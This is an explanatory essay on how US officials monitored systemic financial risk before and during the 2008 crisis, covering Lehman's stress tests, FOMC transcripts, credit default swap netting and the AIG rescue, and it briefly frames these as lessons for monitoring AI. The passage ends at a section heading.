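# Monitoring systemic financial risk before and after the 2008 crisis, and what it teaches about monitoring AI

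## What systemic risk is and what monitoring it requires

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at some financial firms, or in one market, stops the financial system from serving the wider economy. Companies then cannot borrow to pay suppliers and households cannot get mortgages, even if they had no part in the original trouble. The International Association of Deposit Insurers' definition, *Systemic Risk*, likewise requires both an impairment of all or part of the financial system and the potential for serious harm to the real economy. A large loss is not systemic if it stays with the investors who took the risk.

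The crisis of 2007 to 2009 shaped how governments now think about systemic risk. It began with defaults on US subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit, and by the autumn of 2008 it had become a worldwide panic. US officials had no standing system for judging how trouble at one firm would spread to others. Congress and the regulators built one afterwards, with a new data office, regular stress tests of banks and routine monitoring of the whole financial system. Its first large shock came in March 2020. The system's record is relevant to AI because governments that want to monitor the most capable models also have to judge how harm might spread when private firms hold much of the information.

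### How firms that look sound fail together

Losses on subprime mortgages were too small to explain the damage on their own. Estimates at the time put subprime mortgages outstanding in 2007 at well under $1 trillion, and potential losses in the hundreds of billions. World stock markets sometimes lose more than that in a day, as Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank through the crisis, points out in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012). He adds that the fall in dot-com shares a few years earlier destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, at least as much as the later fall in house prices, yet only a short, mild recession followed. He argues that this was because the dot-com losses were spread thinly across many kinds of investor, while the mortgage losses fell on a few firms that had borrowed heavily and for short terms.

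Analysts measure how heavily a firm borrows by its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital (the owners' own money, also called equity). *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, gives the example of a firm with assets of 100 and capital of 20. Its leverage is 5 to 1, and a 10 percent fall in its assets wipes out half its capital. The five largest US investment banks together had leverage of 25.8 to 1 in 2006 and 30.5 to 1 in 2007. At those ratios, a 3 to 4 percent fall in assets would wipe out all their capital. The measure is crude because it treats all assets as equally risky and omits whatever a firm keeps off its balance sheet.

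Much of this borrowing had to be renewed constantly. In a repo, a firm sells a security and agrees to buy it back, usually the next day. This is in effect a short loan with the security as collateral. The lender advances less than the security is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. According to Brookings' *Charting the Financial Crisis*, repo funding of banks and securities dealers tripled in the decade before 2008. Lenders and regulators thought the collateral made a run unlikely. In a run, lenders or depositors rush to get their money out. A run can start even when lenders trust the borrower, because they may fear that others will leave first. Deposit insurance had largely ended runs by ordinary savers, but repo lenders had no such insurance, and they did not want to be left with collateral they would have to sell in a falling market.

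Suppose firms A and B each have assets of 100, with 40 in the same mortgage security and 60 in other loans. Each owes 96 and has capital of 4, so leverage is 25 to 1, close to that of the investment banks in 2006. Each finances the security with overnight repo at a haircut of 5 percent, so lenders advance 38 against the 40.

Now a rumour about A makes its lenders nervous, and they raise the haircut to 20 percent. They will lend only 32 against the same security, and A must find 6 by the next day. It has no spare cash, so it sells. Selling a little hardly helps, because each unit of the security that A sells brings in 1 and takes away 0.8 of borrowing. At the old price A would have to sell 30 of its 40 to satisfy its lenders. Suppose that a sale of this size pushes the price down by 10 percent. B, which has sold nothing and missed no payment, now looks like this:

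| Firm B | Before A sells | After the price falls |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage security | 40 | 36 |
| Other loans | 60 | 60 |
| Debts | 96 | 96 |
| Own capital | 4 | 0 |

A's whole holding now fetches 36, which is 2 less than it owes on the repo, so A has to start selling its other loans too. B has no capital, so its lenders refuse to renew their loans and B is also forced to sell. Forced selling that lowers prices and so forces others to sell is called a fire sale. Losses can also spread through contracts, because the counterparties of A and B, meaning anyone who has lent to them or holds a derivative whose payout depends on them, may not get paid. *The Financial Crisis* (Swagel, 2009), an account by a senior Treasury official of the time, describes how privately negotiated derivatives and repo allowed individual firms to affect others in this way.

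The result depends on the assumed 10 percent fall in price. If the price fell 2 percent, B would lose 0.8 and survive. Even during the crisis, people disagreed about how often real sales move prices as far as 10 percent. Some of the regulators and market participants GAO interviewed had generally not seen asset sales set off downward spirals, while others had. GAO also noted a rival explanation, that mortgage securities had been overpriced and were falling to what they were worth. Bernanke, however, described the spiral as running at full force in March and September 2008. Whether a patient owner of the securities would eventually recover the money depends on which explanation is right. B's outcome is much the same either way, because at 25 to 1 leverage it cannot survive the lower price long enough to benefit from a recovery.

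*A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2010) explains why bargain hunters may not stop a security's price from falling. When a bank is in serious trouble, much of the benefit of any new money from shareholders goes to existing creditors, whose claims come first, so shareholders prefer to shrink the bank instead of putting in more money. The damage then spreads to the wider economy. If the security's price falls so far that a buyer can expect a 20 percent return, a bank with money to lend will want close to 20 percent on a new business loan too. Companies then borrow less and cut investment and jobs.

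### Why supervision of single firms misses this

Traditional supervision, which economists call microprudential, aims to keep each firm from failing. Hanson and his co-authors illustrate the logic with a bank that has $100 of assets. If those assets have a 99.5 percent chance of losing no more than 6 percent in a quarter, $6 of capital limits the risk of failure that quarter to 0.5 percent. Suppose the bank then loses $2. To get back to 6 percent, it can raise $2 of new capital, or it can keep its remaining $4 of capital and shrink its assets to $66.67. A supervisor who cares only about this bank has no reason to prefer one over the other.

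That indifference does no harm when only one bank suffers a loss, because healthier rivals take over the business it gives up. But if many banks suffer the same loss and all choose to shrink, each tries to sell about a third of its assets to buyers who are also trying to sell. The rule that protects each bank then adds to the selling. The alternative is macroprudential supervision, which oversees the system as a whole. To its supervisors, it matters a great deal whether banks respond to losses by shrinking.

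A supervisor who visited B the day before the fire sale would have found its loans in good order and its borrowing backed by collateral. The danger depended on facts outside B's books: that A held the same security, that A's lenders were nervous, and how far the price would drop if A sold. B's managers had little reason to look for those facts, and A's managers had no reason to consider the cost to B when deciding how much to borrow. *Financial Stability Monitoring* (Adrian, Covitz and Liang, 2013) compares this cost to pollution, except that it appears only in bad times. In good times, a firm can fail with little effect on others.

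A and B don't have to be large, either. Congressional Research Service's *Macroprudential Oversight* calls "too big to fail" a misleading description of systemic risk because it leaves out the panicky reactions that can magnify many kinds of events. A 2009 report to the G20 governments by the IMF and two other international bodies warned that judgments of which firms matter to the system will change with time and conditions. A fixed list of dangerous firms is therefore a weak substitute for continued monitoring.

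Officials widely accepted the case for system-wide supervision after 2008. But Kress and Zhang (2024) argue in *The Macroprudential Myth* that the shift to such supervision was more claimed than real, and they count stress tests and capital buffers among the "supposed" macroprudential tools.

### Shocks and vulnerabilities

A shock is the event that sets off a crisis, and a vulnerability is a standing weakness that makes the shock's effect larger. In the example, the rumour about A is the shock, and the vulnerabilities are leverage of 25 to 1, overnight borrowing and the shared holding. Some cases involve both. Adrian and his co-authors, for example, treat an asset bubble as a vulnerability and its bursting as a shock.

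Separating shocks from weaknesses answers an obvious objection to monitoring, that hardly anyone saw the 2008 crisis coming. In *Monitoring the Financial System*, Bernanke (2013) conceded that neither the Federal Reserve nor economists in general had predicted it. He argued that shocks of some kind are inevitable, so a monitor should look mainly for the weaknesses that amplify them. Those weaknesses exist before the shock, so a monitor can at least try to measure them. It can then recognise that a rumour would be enough to set off a crisis without having to guess which rumour will start.

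Adrian and colleagues put the idea into a small model. Let *p* be the price of risk, meaning the extra return that investors demand for bearing it, *s* the size of a shock and *v* the level of vulnerability. They make three assumptions:

- *p* rises with *s*.
- *p* rises faster with *s* when *v* is high.
- When *s* is small, *p* is lower the higher *v* is.

On a graph of *p* against *s*, the line for a fragile system therefore starts below the line for a robust one and crosses it as shocks grow. In calm years the fragile system supplies cheaper credit and looks healthier, so a monitor that treats low market prices of risk as a sign of safety will be most reassured when it should be worried. The model also implies that safety makes credit more expensive in every ordinary year and helps only in rare bad ones, which makes it hard to defend politically. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig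 dispute this cost, arguing that banks could fund themselves with more capital without necessarily making credit more expensive. The paper acknowledges their objection.

### Four tests of a monitor

In *Systemic Risk Monitoring and Financial Stability* (2013), Liang calls for better data, better models of how shocks grow, and better communication among authorities. GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2009), which describes what a reformed regulatory system should look like, adds the authority to carry out a mission and the ability to act on emerging risks in time. Swagel, writing from inside the Treasury, says law and time were among the tightest constraints. Together, these accounts suggest four tests for any monitor: data, a way to interpret them, authority to act, and speed.

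For A and B, a monitor needs to know who holds the security, who lends against it, at what haircut and for how long. Before the crisis the Federal Reserve had, in Bernanke's words, "only very limited information" about trends in the credit that dealers gave to investors. Lightly regulated firms typically did not have to report figures that would have revealed their risks. Some large banks could not have supplied good figures anyway, because their systems could not promptly and accurately add up their exposures to a given counterparty. A data gap exists when information needed to judge a risk is missing or is held by an authority that cannot share it.

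Interpretation means using such figures to reach a conclusion like "if A sells 30, B fails". That requires estimating how prices respond to selling and knowing which firms are tied to each other, and the data alone do not provide either. GAO reported in March 2009 testimony that regulators had compared several large firms on stress testing, credit risk and mortgage securities, but had not consistently used the results to look for risks to the financial system.

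Authority includes the power to reduce a vulnerability in quiet times, for instance by making A hold more capital, and the power to step in once a run has begun. US officials lacked much of both over nonbanks, which are firms that lend, borrow or invest without being banks. According to Brookings, they had no means of managing a nonbank's failure or of injecting capital into the financial system. Swagel advises academics who propose to "force" banks to do something to cite the section of the legal code that allows it. Legal power also does little if supervisors don't use it. GAO testified that regulators found numerous weaknesses in stress testing at large firms, but its limited review found no case in which they responded aggressively.

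Monitoring also has to be fast. A's lenders can change their terms overnight, while the supervisor in the Hanson example checks the bank once a quarter. Bernanke acknowledged that capital ratios tend to be backward-looking and can be slow to reflect rapid changes. A quarterly report might accurately show that B's capital was gone, but only weeks after B had closed.

### Who watched what in the United States in 2006

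By early 2008 banks held only 36 percent of outstanding credit, down from 69 percent in 1980, according to the Brookings charts. Other kinds of institution held the rest, and regulators had not extended their oversight to match. GAO counted almost a dozen federal agencies and hundreds of state agencies that shared financial oversight. The table shows the parts of this system that mattered most in the crisis, as Bernanke, GAO and Swagel describe them.

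| Firms | Who watched them in 2006 | Where the watching stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and the companies that own them | The Federal Reserve for holding companies; for the banks themselves, the Federal Reserve or another agency, depending on the charter | Examiners looked at the soundness of each firm |
| Five large investment banks, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The firms had opted in to supervision of the whole group, and no statute stood behind it |
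| American International Group (AIG), an insurer | State and foreign insurance regulators; the Office of Thrift Supervision for the parent company | Very little oversight reached the unit that dealt in derivatives |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored mortgage companies | The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight | The Treasury sought stronger powers for it in 2006 and failed to get them through Congress |
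| Hedge funds | Their lenders, and indirectly the regulators of those lenders | Typically no capital rules |
| Off-balance-sheet vehicles and many nonbank mortgage lenders | For the most part, nobody | No regulator limited their leverage |

The Treasury made policy and proposed laws, and left day-to-day supervision to the specialist agencies. The closest thing to a joint forum was the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, set up after the 1987 stock market crash. Its members were the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures markets. Henry Paulson revived the group when he became Treasury Secretary in the summer of 2006, and its members met regularly to share information about markets. The regulators of AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were not members. GAO found that no regulator was responsible for assessing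 risks across the whole financial system. If A had been an investment bank and B a bank holding company, the SEC would have seen A's balance sheet and the Federal Reserve would have seen B's, but no one would have been responsible for comparing them.

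## What officials saw and missed, 2006 to August 2008

Nobody had the job of watching the whole financial system in 2006, but some officials expected trouble. When Paulson arrived at the Treasury that summer, he told his staff to prepare for a financial shock, because he thought credit had been easy for so long that many firms were not ready for one. Swagel, who joined the Treasury that December as assistant secretary for economic policy, describes the preparations. He concedes that an insider's history will look defensive, but several of the failures he reports are his own department's.

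### The Treasury's list of shocks

The staff considered emergencies from outside finance, such as a terrorist attack, a natural disaster or a massive power blackout. They also considered emergencies that began in markets, such as the failure of a major financial institution, a default by a large government borrower or huge losses at hedge funds, and slower troubles, such as a jump in energy prices or a disorderly move in the dollar. They looked for ways to reduce the risks beforehand and sketched responses, expecting the details to depend on the event. None of these events seemed imminent to them.

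Paulson's reference point was 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debts and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) came close to collapse. The staff knew that hedge funds, derivatives and securitisation (the packaging of loans into securities for investors) had all grown since then. They thought these changes were good on the whole but did not know how the new arrangements would behave under stress. Robert Steel, the under secretary for domestic finance, warned them that assets which had seemed unrelated would move together in a financial crisis. He gave the example of office towers. Before September 2001 an investor could sensibly spread risk by owning towers in several cities, but after the attacks the returns on all of them moved together.

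The list of shocks included the one that mattered most, the failure of a major firm. But Swagel describes no parallel effort to measure vulnerabilities, such as how much the investment banks borrowed overnight or which firms held the same securities.

### What the foreclosure models left out

By early 2007 subprime lenders were going out of business. Steel called the agencies together and asked how bad the housing market would get. Economists at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve separately built statistical models relating foreclosures to unemployment, house prices and past foreclosure rates. The Federal Reserve pooled data from the states. The Treasury tracked the country as a whole and the states with high or rising foreclosures, then used private economic forecasts to project foreclosures. In May 2007 the Treasury told the other agencies that the stock of foreclosed homes would keep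 growing that year and that the problem would peak in 2008 and then subside.

The Treasury's model did not measure underwriting, meaning how carefully lenders had checked that borrowers could repay. So it treated a loan made in 2006 much like one made in 2002. Staff from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, pointed out the omission. They had already reported that the housing market was bad, was getting worse and would hurt the banks.

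Figures the Federal Reserve published in July 2008 support the FDIC's account. Subprime loans made from 2005 to early 2007 defaulted far more often than earlier ones, and often within months. Many of these loans had a low starting rate that ended after two years, yet defaults did not jump when it ended. Swagel infers that many borrowers could not afford even the first payments, or stopped paying once the house was worth less than the loan. A model that explained defaults by the state of the economy could not have predicted this.

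Even an accurate forecast of foreclosures would not have shown which firms would lose money, because securitisation had spread the loans among investors. In August 2007 investors stopped buying asset-backed commercial paper, the short-term debt that financed many banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles. Treasury officials compared the problem to mad cow disease because investors could not tell which securities were bad and so refused all of them.

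The Treasury backed two remedies, but neither came about. The first was a "Super SIV", a common pool where banks would put the vehicles' assets until trading resumed. The banks took the assets back onto their own balance sheets instead. Swagel later concluded that the pool would have been of little use, because the banks were short of capital and a pause in selling would not have given them any. The second was a database that would let investors trace a security back to the individual mortgages and their lenders. The companies that collected mortgage payments were too busy with struggling borrowers to compile records on old loans. Swagel was surprised that investors had not demanded such a database from the beginning.

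### Bear Stearns and the options of March 2008

In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns lost the confidence of its repo lenders and derivatives counterparties and quickly ran out of cash, as Frontline's *From Bear to Lehman* (2012) recounts. Over the weekend of 14 March the Federal Reserve financed J.P. Morgan's purchase of the bank, taking on most of the risk of loss on a $29 billion portfolio. Bear Stearns had collapsed so fast that officials thought markets were unprepared for a bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve then opened a facility to lend to securities dealers. It had not lent directly to nonbanks since the Great Depression, according to *Financial Crisis The Endgame*. The new facility seemed to Swagel and many Wall Street economists to remove the danger that another large firm would suddenly fail because it ran out of cash.

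Until that weekend the Treasury had urged financial firms to raise capital but had not considered spending public money on them. Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari now wrote a memo on what to do in another emergency, and took it through more than a dozen drafts with the Federal Reserve in March and April. It listed four options:

- buy the troubled assets;
- insure them;
- put capital into banks by buying stakes in them;
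- refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee.

Outside economists had estimated that US financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. In light of that estimate, the memo outlined a $500 billion fund. Its premise was that the system had too little capital, a better diagnosis than the one behind the Super SIV.

All four options needed approval from Congress, and Treasury officials saw no prospect of getting it. Swagel calls it "unimaginable" that Congress would have approved such a fund while the economy was still growing and tax rebates were about to reach households, and doubly so if the fund was to be held in reserve. Paulson and Bernanke could ask for the money only by declaring that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late. They did ask in September, when the options became the basis of the government's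 rescue fund. The Treasury did not ask in April, so it is unknown whether Congress would have refused then.

The pressure then seemed to ease. During the second quarter, the Treasury came to expect that housing would stop reducing economic growth by the end of the year.

### What the Federal Reserve's committee could not see

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Federal Reserve body that sets interest rates, publishes transcripts of its meetings after about five years, so readers can compare what its members believed in 2008 with what happened next. *Lending Blind*, a short 2015 paper from the Levy Institute, uses the transcripts to argue that the committee badly misunderstood the nonbanks.

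In January 2008 members discussed the bond insurers, companies that promise to pay investors if a bond defaults. William Dudley of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told them there was "quite a bit of cloudiness about what their true condition is". In the Levy Institute's reading, the Federal Reserve did not know what assets the insurers held or whom they had insured. If so, it could not have worked out which banks would lose protection if an insurer failed.

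The Federal Reserve's lack of data on the run on Bear Stearns was more surprising. In late June, three months after the rescue, the New York Fed supervisor Arthur Angulo told the committee that the Fed still had no hard numbers on what the run had consisted of. The New York Fed was by then testing the surviving investment banks against a similar run, even though it had not been able to measure the first one. According to the Levy Institute, it also learned what collateral it had received from borrowers such as Lehman Brothers only after making the loans.

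James Bullard, president of the St. Louis Fed, nevertheless thought the danger was passing. At the 25 June meeting, he argued that systemic risk depends on surprise and that the failure of a troubled firm would by then surprise few people (Federal Reserve 2008, transcript of 25 June). On 5 August, he said that systemic risk had fallen "dramatically and possibly to zero". He reasoned that healthy firms had watched the turmoil for a year, knew which of their trading partners were weak, and would have prepared out of self-interest (Federal Reserve 2008, transcript of 5 August).

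Bullard was right that a sudden failure does more damage than one people have had time to prepare for. But a firm can know that Lehman is weak without knowing how much the firm's other trading partners would lose if Lehman failed, and the Federal Reserve did not know that either. Private precautions can also harm the system. The fire sale at firms A and B began when A's nervous lenders took precautions.

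Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed agreed with Bullard. The Levy Institute also counts Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed as a strong supporter, and Lacker did praise the discussion. But he called systemic risk "a notoriously slippery concept" and asked his colleagues to set out the theories behind their views. He had seen no convincing case that the markets in which the Federal Reserve had intervened were failing in a way that justified the intervention.

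Several others at the August meeting saw the situation differently:

| Speaker | Assessment on 5 August 2008 |
|---|---|
| Janet Yellen, San Francisco Fed | The credit crunch had intensified, and tighter credit, job losses and foreclosures could still feed on one another |
| Eric Rosengren, Boston Fed | The failure of one or more relatively large financial institutions was "a real possibility" |
| Timothy Geithner, New York Fed | Signalling an earlier rise in interest rates could increase the risk of a much more severe financial crisis |
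| Kevin Warsh, Federal Reserve governor | Financial institutions were in worse condition than market prices suggested |

Bullard also thought that a new law had dealt with the threat from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Warsh replied that "bill signings don't always solve problems", and Swagel later judged that the law had come too late to keep the two companies solvent. The committee did not act on Bullard's view. Members had already agreed in June to extend the emergency lending programmes, as Bernanke reminded them on 24 July (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Conference Call*, 2008). Bullard's remark shows how much informed officials disagreed a month before the crisis peaked, and did not represent the Federal Reserve's position.

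### The tests that Lehman failed

After the Bear Stearns rescue, the New York Fed and the SEC sent teams to the four largest remaining investment banks: Lehman, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The SEC regulated these banks but left the New York Fed to design tougher stress tests. The tests checked whether a firm had enough cash to survive a run (liquidity), not whether its assets were worth more than its debts (capital). *The Bankruptcy of Lehman*, a chapter of the report by Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, quotes a July 2008 email in which a New York Fed official told colleagues that capital "isn't too relevant if you're suffering a massive run".

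The New York Fed named its first two scenarios "Bear Stearns" and "Bear Stearns Light". In May, Lehman came out $84 billion short of cash in the first and $15 billion short in the milder one, according to Frontline. The New York Fed then changed the assumptions and tried again. It presented the new results in the Federal Reserve's *Primary Dealer Monitoring* (2008), dated 25 June, the same day that Bullard told the FOMC systemic risk had diminished considerably.

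The June test covered four weeks and assumed that lenders without collateral would renew nothing. Lenders holding the safest securities as collateral, the kind the Federal Reserve accepts in its market operations, would all stay. Lenders holding other bonds would withdraw 20 percent of their funding if the bonds were liquid (easy to sell), half if they were less liquid and all of it if they were illiquid. The test also allowed for hedge funds withdrawing cash and for counterparties demanding more collateral. Lehman's results were as follows.

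| Lehman over four weeks | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Unsecured borrowing that lenders do not renew | 14 |
| Secured borrowing that lenders do not renew | 32 |
| Loan commitments and other obligations | 8 |
| Collateral calls and other operating outflows | 13 |
| **Cash required** (after rounding) | **66** |
| **Cash available** | **51** |
| **Shortfall** | **15** |

Nearly half the cash drain came from secured loans, which lenders and regulators had thought unlikely to be withdrawn suddenly. The New York Fed concluded that Lehman was weak because it issued commercial paper that had to be renewed overnight and used overnight loans to finance assets that were hard to sell. It advised Lehman to borrow for longer, sell some of the assets or hold more cash, to improve its position by $15 billion.

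Lehman ran its own tests that month on similar assumptions and reported that it had passed with more than $13 billion to spare. The results of all the tests ranged from a shortfall of $84 billion to that surplus. Some of that spread reflects how severe a run each test assumed, and all the figures were estimates. Lehman also had a reputation to protect. Merrill Lynch officials say they warned the New York Fed and the SEC in March that Lehman was probably exaggerating its liquidity.

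Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate Lehman's collapse, later found that by June the firm could not easily turn significant parts of its reported liquidity into cash. According to Courthouse News, he said Lehman once claimed $41 billion of liquidity without disclosing that more than $15 billion of it was already committed elsewhere. If the New York Fed's $51 billion included assets of that kind, the true shortfall was larger than $15 billion.

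The failed tests led to very little action. Valukas (2010) recounts the events in a passage of *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* that is reproduced in *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010). It ends, "It does not appear that any agency required any action of Lehman". Officials had by then opened the new lending facility, which the June test did not count among Lehman's sources of cash. They may have thought a shortfall less dangerous when the firm could borrow from the Federal Reserve, but the passage does not give that as the reason.

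The officials' main explanation was that they lacked authority. In June 2008, Geithner wrote in the Financial Times that the Federal Reserve had "broad responsibility for financial stability not matched by direct authority". Bernanke later said that the Federal Reserve had not supervised Lehman and had only the "nuclear option" of letting the firm fail. This defence is stronger for the Federal Reserve than for the SEC. Valukas thought the SEC could have used its voluntary supervision programme to make Lehman act. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC after the crisis, called that programme understaffed and badly designed, but accepted that her agency "could have pushed the limits of our authority" further than it did.

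Fear of starting a panic also held officials back. On 8 August the Federal Reserve economist Pat Parkinson circulated a plan for assessing Lehman's privately negotiated derivatives, which he thought might pose systemic risk. The New York Fed would have needed the underlying contracts to do this properly, and one official warned that requesting them would be "a huge negative signal". Another doubted that the answers would arrive in time to be useful.

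Phil Angelides, who chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, told Frontline that officials had in a sense turned a blind eye. By August 2008, though, they faced a real dilemma, because singling out a weak firm for questions could have frightened the lenders it depended on. Officials needed to collect this information before it became urgent. If every dealer had been filing the same report each month since 2006, no one would have taken another request as a sign of trouble.

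### Missing data or a missing frame

The Levy Institute's evidence supports the explanation that officials failed because they lacked the data. A rival explanation is that they had many of the facts but no account of how finance works that would have connected them.

Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2014) argue in *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008* that officials lacked a frame for connecting the problems they discussed. They applied topic modelling to FOMC transcripts from 2000 to 2008, using software to group words that tend to appear together and then interpreting each group as a subject of discussion. Macroeconomics (growth, employment and inflation) dominated throughout, and the issues behind the crisis appeared as separate subjects that the committee never connected. They also read the transcripts closely and reached the same view. Members talked about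 houses, subprime loans and securities, but did not work out how falling house prices would damage the firms that held the securities. A later version, *Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017), appeared in the *American Sociological Review*.

Stephen Golub, Ayse Kaya and Michael Reay (2014) used simpler counts, which they summarised on VoxEU. They searched FOMC transcripts for collateralised debt obligations, which repackage mortgage securities and other debt, and credit default swaps, which insure against default. Both products were at the centre of the crisis, but members hardly mentioned either between 2004 and 2006. The researchers also searched the Federal Reserve's public documents from 1998 to 2008 for LTCM, the fund whose near-collapse Paulson had in mind, and found it in 12 of 14,253 documents. The division that supervised banks came up only eight times at FOMC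 meetings between 1996 and 2007, although the Federal Reserve employed about 2,500 supervisory staff.

The two teams disagree about the cause. Fligstein and his colleagues blame macroeconomic theory. Golub and his co-authors give abstract theory a smaller part, because they found the committee's discussions pragmatic. They put more weight on the belief that central banks can clean up after a bubble bursts, which the mild recession after the dot-com crash had seemed to confirm. They also blame the routine of the meetings, where members read out prepared statements of about five minutes and then had to agree on an interest rate, with supervisors rarely in the room. The teams come close to agreeing about the staff forecasts that anchored each meeting, which came from a model with little finance in it. In September 2007 the research director told the committee that much of what had happened in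 markets did not directly feed into the models.

Both studies share a weakness. The FOMC meets to set interest rates, so its transcripts would be full of macroeconomics whatever its members understood about Wall Street. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors made many of the crucial decisions on emergency lending, and, as the Levy Institute points out, it does not publish transcripts. A low word count also can't by itself show that members were unconcerned. Mentions of the two products rose in 2007 and fell in 2008, as the crisis got worse. Golub and his co-authors plausibly attribute the fall to members turning from diagnosis to containing the damage.

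The foreclosure forecast of May 2007 supports the view that officials lacked a framework for interpreting information more than the information itself. The Treasury had left bad underwriting out of the forecast, although the FDIC already knew about it. The August 2008 meeting also supports this view, at least in part, since Bullard and Rosengren had the same briefings and reached nearly opposite conclusions. But Bullard's argument depended on the claim that healthy firms had prepared for weak ones to fail, and the Federal Reserve did not have the data on firms' exposures to one another that could have tested it.

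Better data or better theory would have helped in 2007, but by the summer of 2008 the larger obstacle was that officials could not, or would not, act on what they already knew. In June, the New York Fed had a usable estimate of Lehman's shortfall, a sound idea of how a run would unfold, and a list of remedies. It lacked the power to impose them, and the SEC did not fully use the power it had. Earlier, in the spring, the Treasury had a plan to recapitalise the banks but did not expect Congress to pay for it.

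Over a longer period, the lack of data is harder to separate from the lack of a frame for interpreting it, because officials seldom collect information when they do not see why it matters. In September 1998, after the rescue of LTCM, the Federal Reserve governor Laurence Meyer told the FOMC that reporters who knew more about the fund than he did were calling him. He urged his colleagues to study the episode. They mentioned it twice at their meetings from 1999 to 2006, both times in passing.

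## Analysis made in days, September to December 2008

The Treasury made one thorough study of failing firms before the worst weeks of the crisis, when officials had only days and sometimes hours to make decisions. On 28 July 2008 Paulson told his staff to find out whether Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were solvent, and the Treasury hired a team from Morgan Stanley to examine their books. The companies' regulator had declared that month that both had enough capital, under a legal definition that counted tax assets they could use only once they were profitable again. Swagel recalls that after several weeks the team reported that both companies looked deeply insolvent. The government took control of them on 7 September.

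### Lehman Brothers

Over the weekend of 13 and 14 September, officials had to judge whether they could save Lehman and, if not, whether the financial system could withstand its failure. They looked for a buyer, as they had for Bear Stearns, but found none that would take the firm with any realistic amount of government help. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday.

The Treasury thought the financial system could bear Lehman's failure, because Lehman's managers had had months to raise capital or sell the firm and everyone who dealt with it had had as long to prepare. Bullard had argued much the same in August, and the FOMC still had no data to test this. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Alternatives* (2008), a staff paper of 11 September, tracked Lehman's share price and the cost of insuring investment banks' debt. The market briefing in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal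 Open Market Committee* (2008), prepared for 16 September, had 33 charts and tables, mostly of share prices, interest rates, bond spreads and currencies, but none showed who had lent to Lehman.

Officials prepared for trouble among securities dealers. The Federal Reserve accepted a wider range of collateral for its emergency loans, and ten large banks set up a shared pool of cash, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008). On Monday, the Treasury thought the day had gone well. Swagel writes that he and his colleagues had not foreseen a money market fund's losses on Lehman's debt or the shock to foreign investors, who had expected a rescue. He thinks the Treasury might have anticipated the investors' shock but could hardly have anticipated the fund's losses. The reverse seems at least as plausible, since a regulator can ask a fund what it holds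 but has to guess what foreign investors expect.

### Why $400 billion became $5 billion

When Lehman failed, firms that had insured its debt through credit default swaps also had to pay the buyers of that protection. The figures usually quoted are about $400 billion in feared payments and about $5.2 billion that changed hands the following month. The first figure was a guess and the two were counted differently, so their ratio is only rough. Still, a gap of this kind can arise in a small example.

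Suppose three dealers have sold each other protection against a Lehman default. To keep the sums simple, each contract pays its full amount.

| Dealer | Owes | Is owed | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 to Y | 90 by Z | Pays 10 |
| Y | 100 to Z | 100 by X | Zero |
| Z | 90 to X | 100 by Y | Receives 10 |
| **All three** | **290** | **290** | **10 changes hands** |

The contracts add up to 290, but a single payment of 10 from X to Z settles all of them. No dealer can work this out alone. X knows that it owes Y 100 and that Z owes it 90, but it has not seen the contract between Y and Z. Two dealers cannot cancel their debts to each other either, because each pair has only one contract. Finding the settlement requires someone who can see all three contracts. Dealers had negotiated the swaps on Lehman privately, and in September 2008 no regulator had a complete list of them. Anyone trying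 to judge the danger could therefore add up the amounts sold but not subtract the offsetting ones.

The fear had some basis, though. Suppose Z goes bankrupt for some other reason before the contracts settle. X still owes Y 100 and may recover little of the 90 it was expecting, so its loss could be close to 100 instead of 10. If X has capital of 50, it fails too, and Y does not get its money. A net figure is therefore reliable only while everyone pays. The swaps on Lehman settled after governments had supported several large firms. Even if officials had known the net total in September, they would still have needed to know which dealers depended on which others.

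### AIG

AIG ran out of money the day after Lehman's bankruptcy. Its credit default swaps insured other assets, and its insurance business reached far beyond Wall Street. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve again had to judge whether the financial system could bear a failure, and this time they concluded that it could not.

They reasoned from what AIG did and who relied on it. AIG was one of the world's largest insurers, with $1 trillion in assets. It guaranteed returns on large mutual funds that held Americans' retirement savings. It also guaranteed bank loans, so its failure would have forced banks to find more capital. Money markets had more exposure to AIG than to Lehman. Swagel's account doesn't estimate the losses from any of these connections. Still, the analysis was better than the one for Lehman, because they worked out who would be hurt instead of assuming that those exposed had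 prepared.

Only the Federal Reserve could provide the money in time. It lent AIG $85 billion, and Treasury staff then spent weeks at the New York Fed negotiating terms for the support package announced on 8 October. The government later replaced Federal Reserve lending with money from its rescue fund, because AIG needed capital that it did not have to repay quickly. In 2009, Swagel called the company "a black hole for taxpayer money" and acknowledged that the rescue might later be judged unfavorably. Officials had misjudged how much AIG would need. It is harder to say whether they also misjudged the damage a bankruptcy would have caused, since AIG never went bankrupt.

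### Could the Federal Reserve have lent to Lehman?

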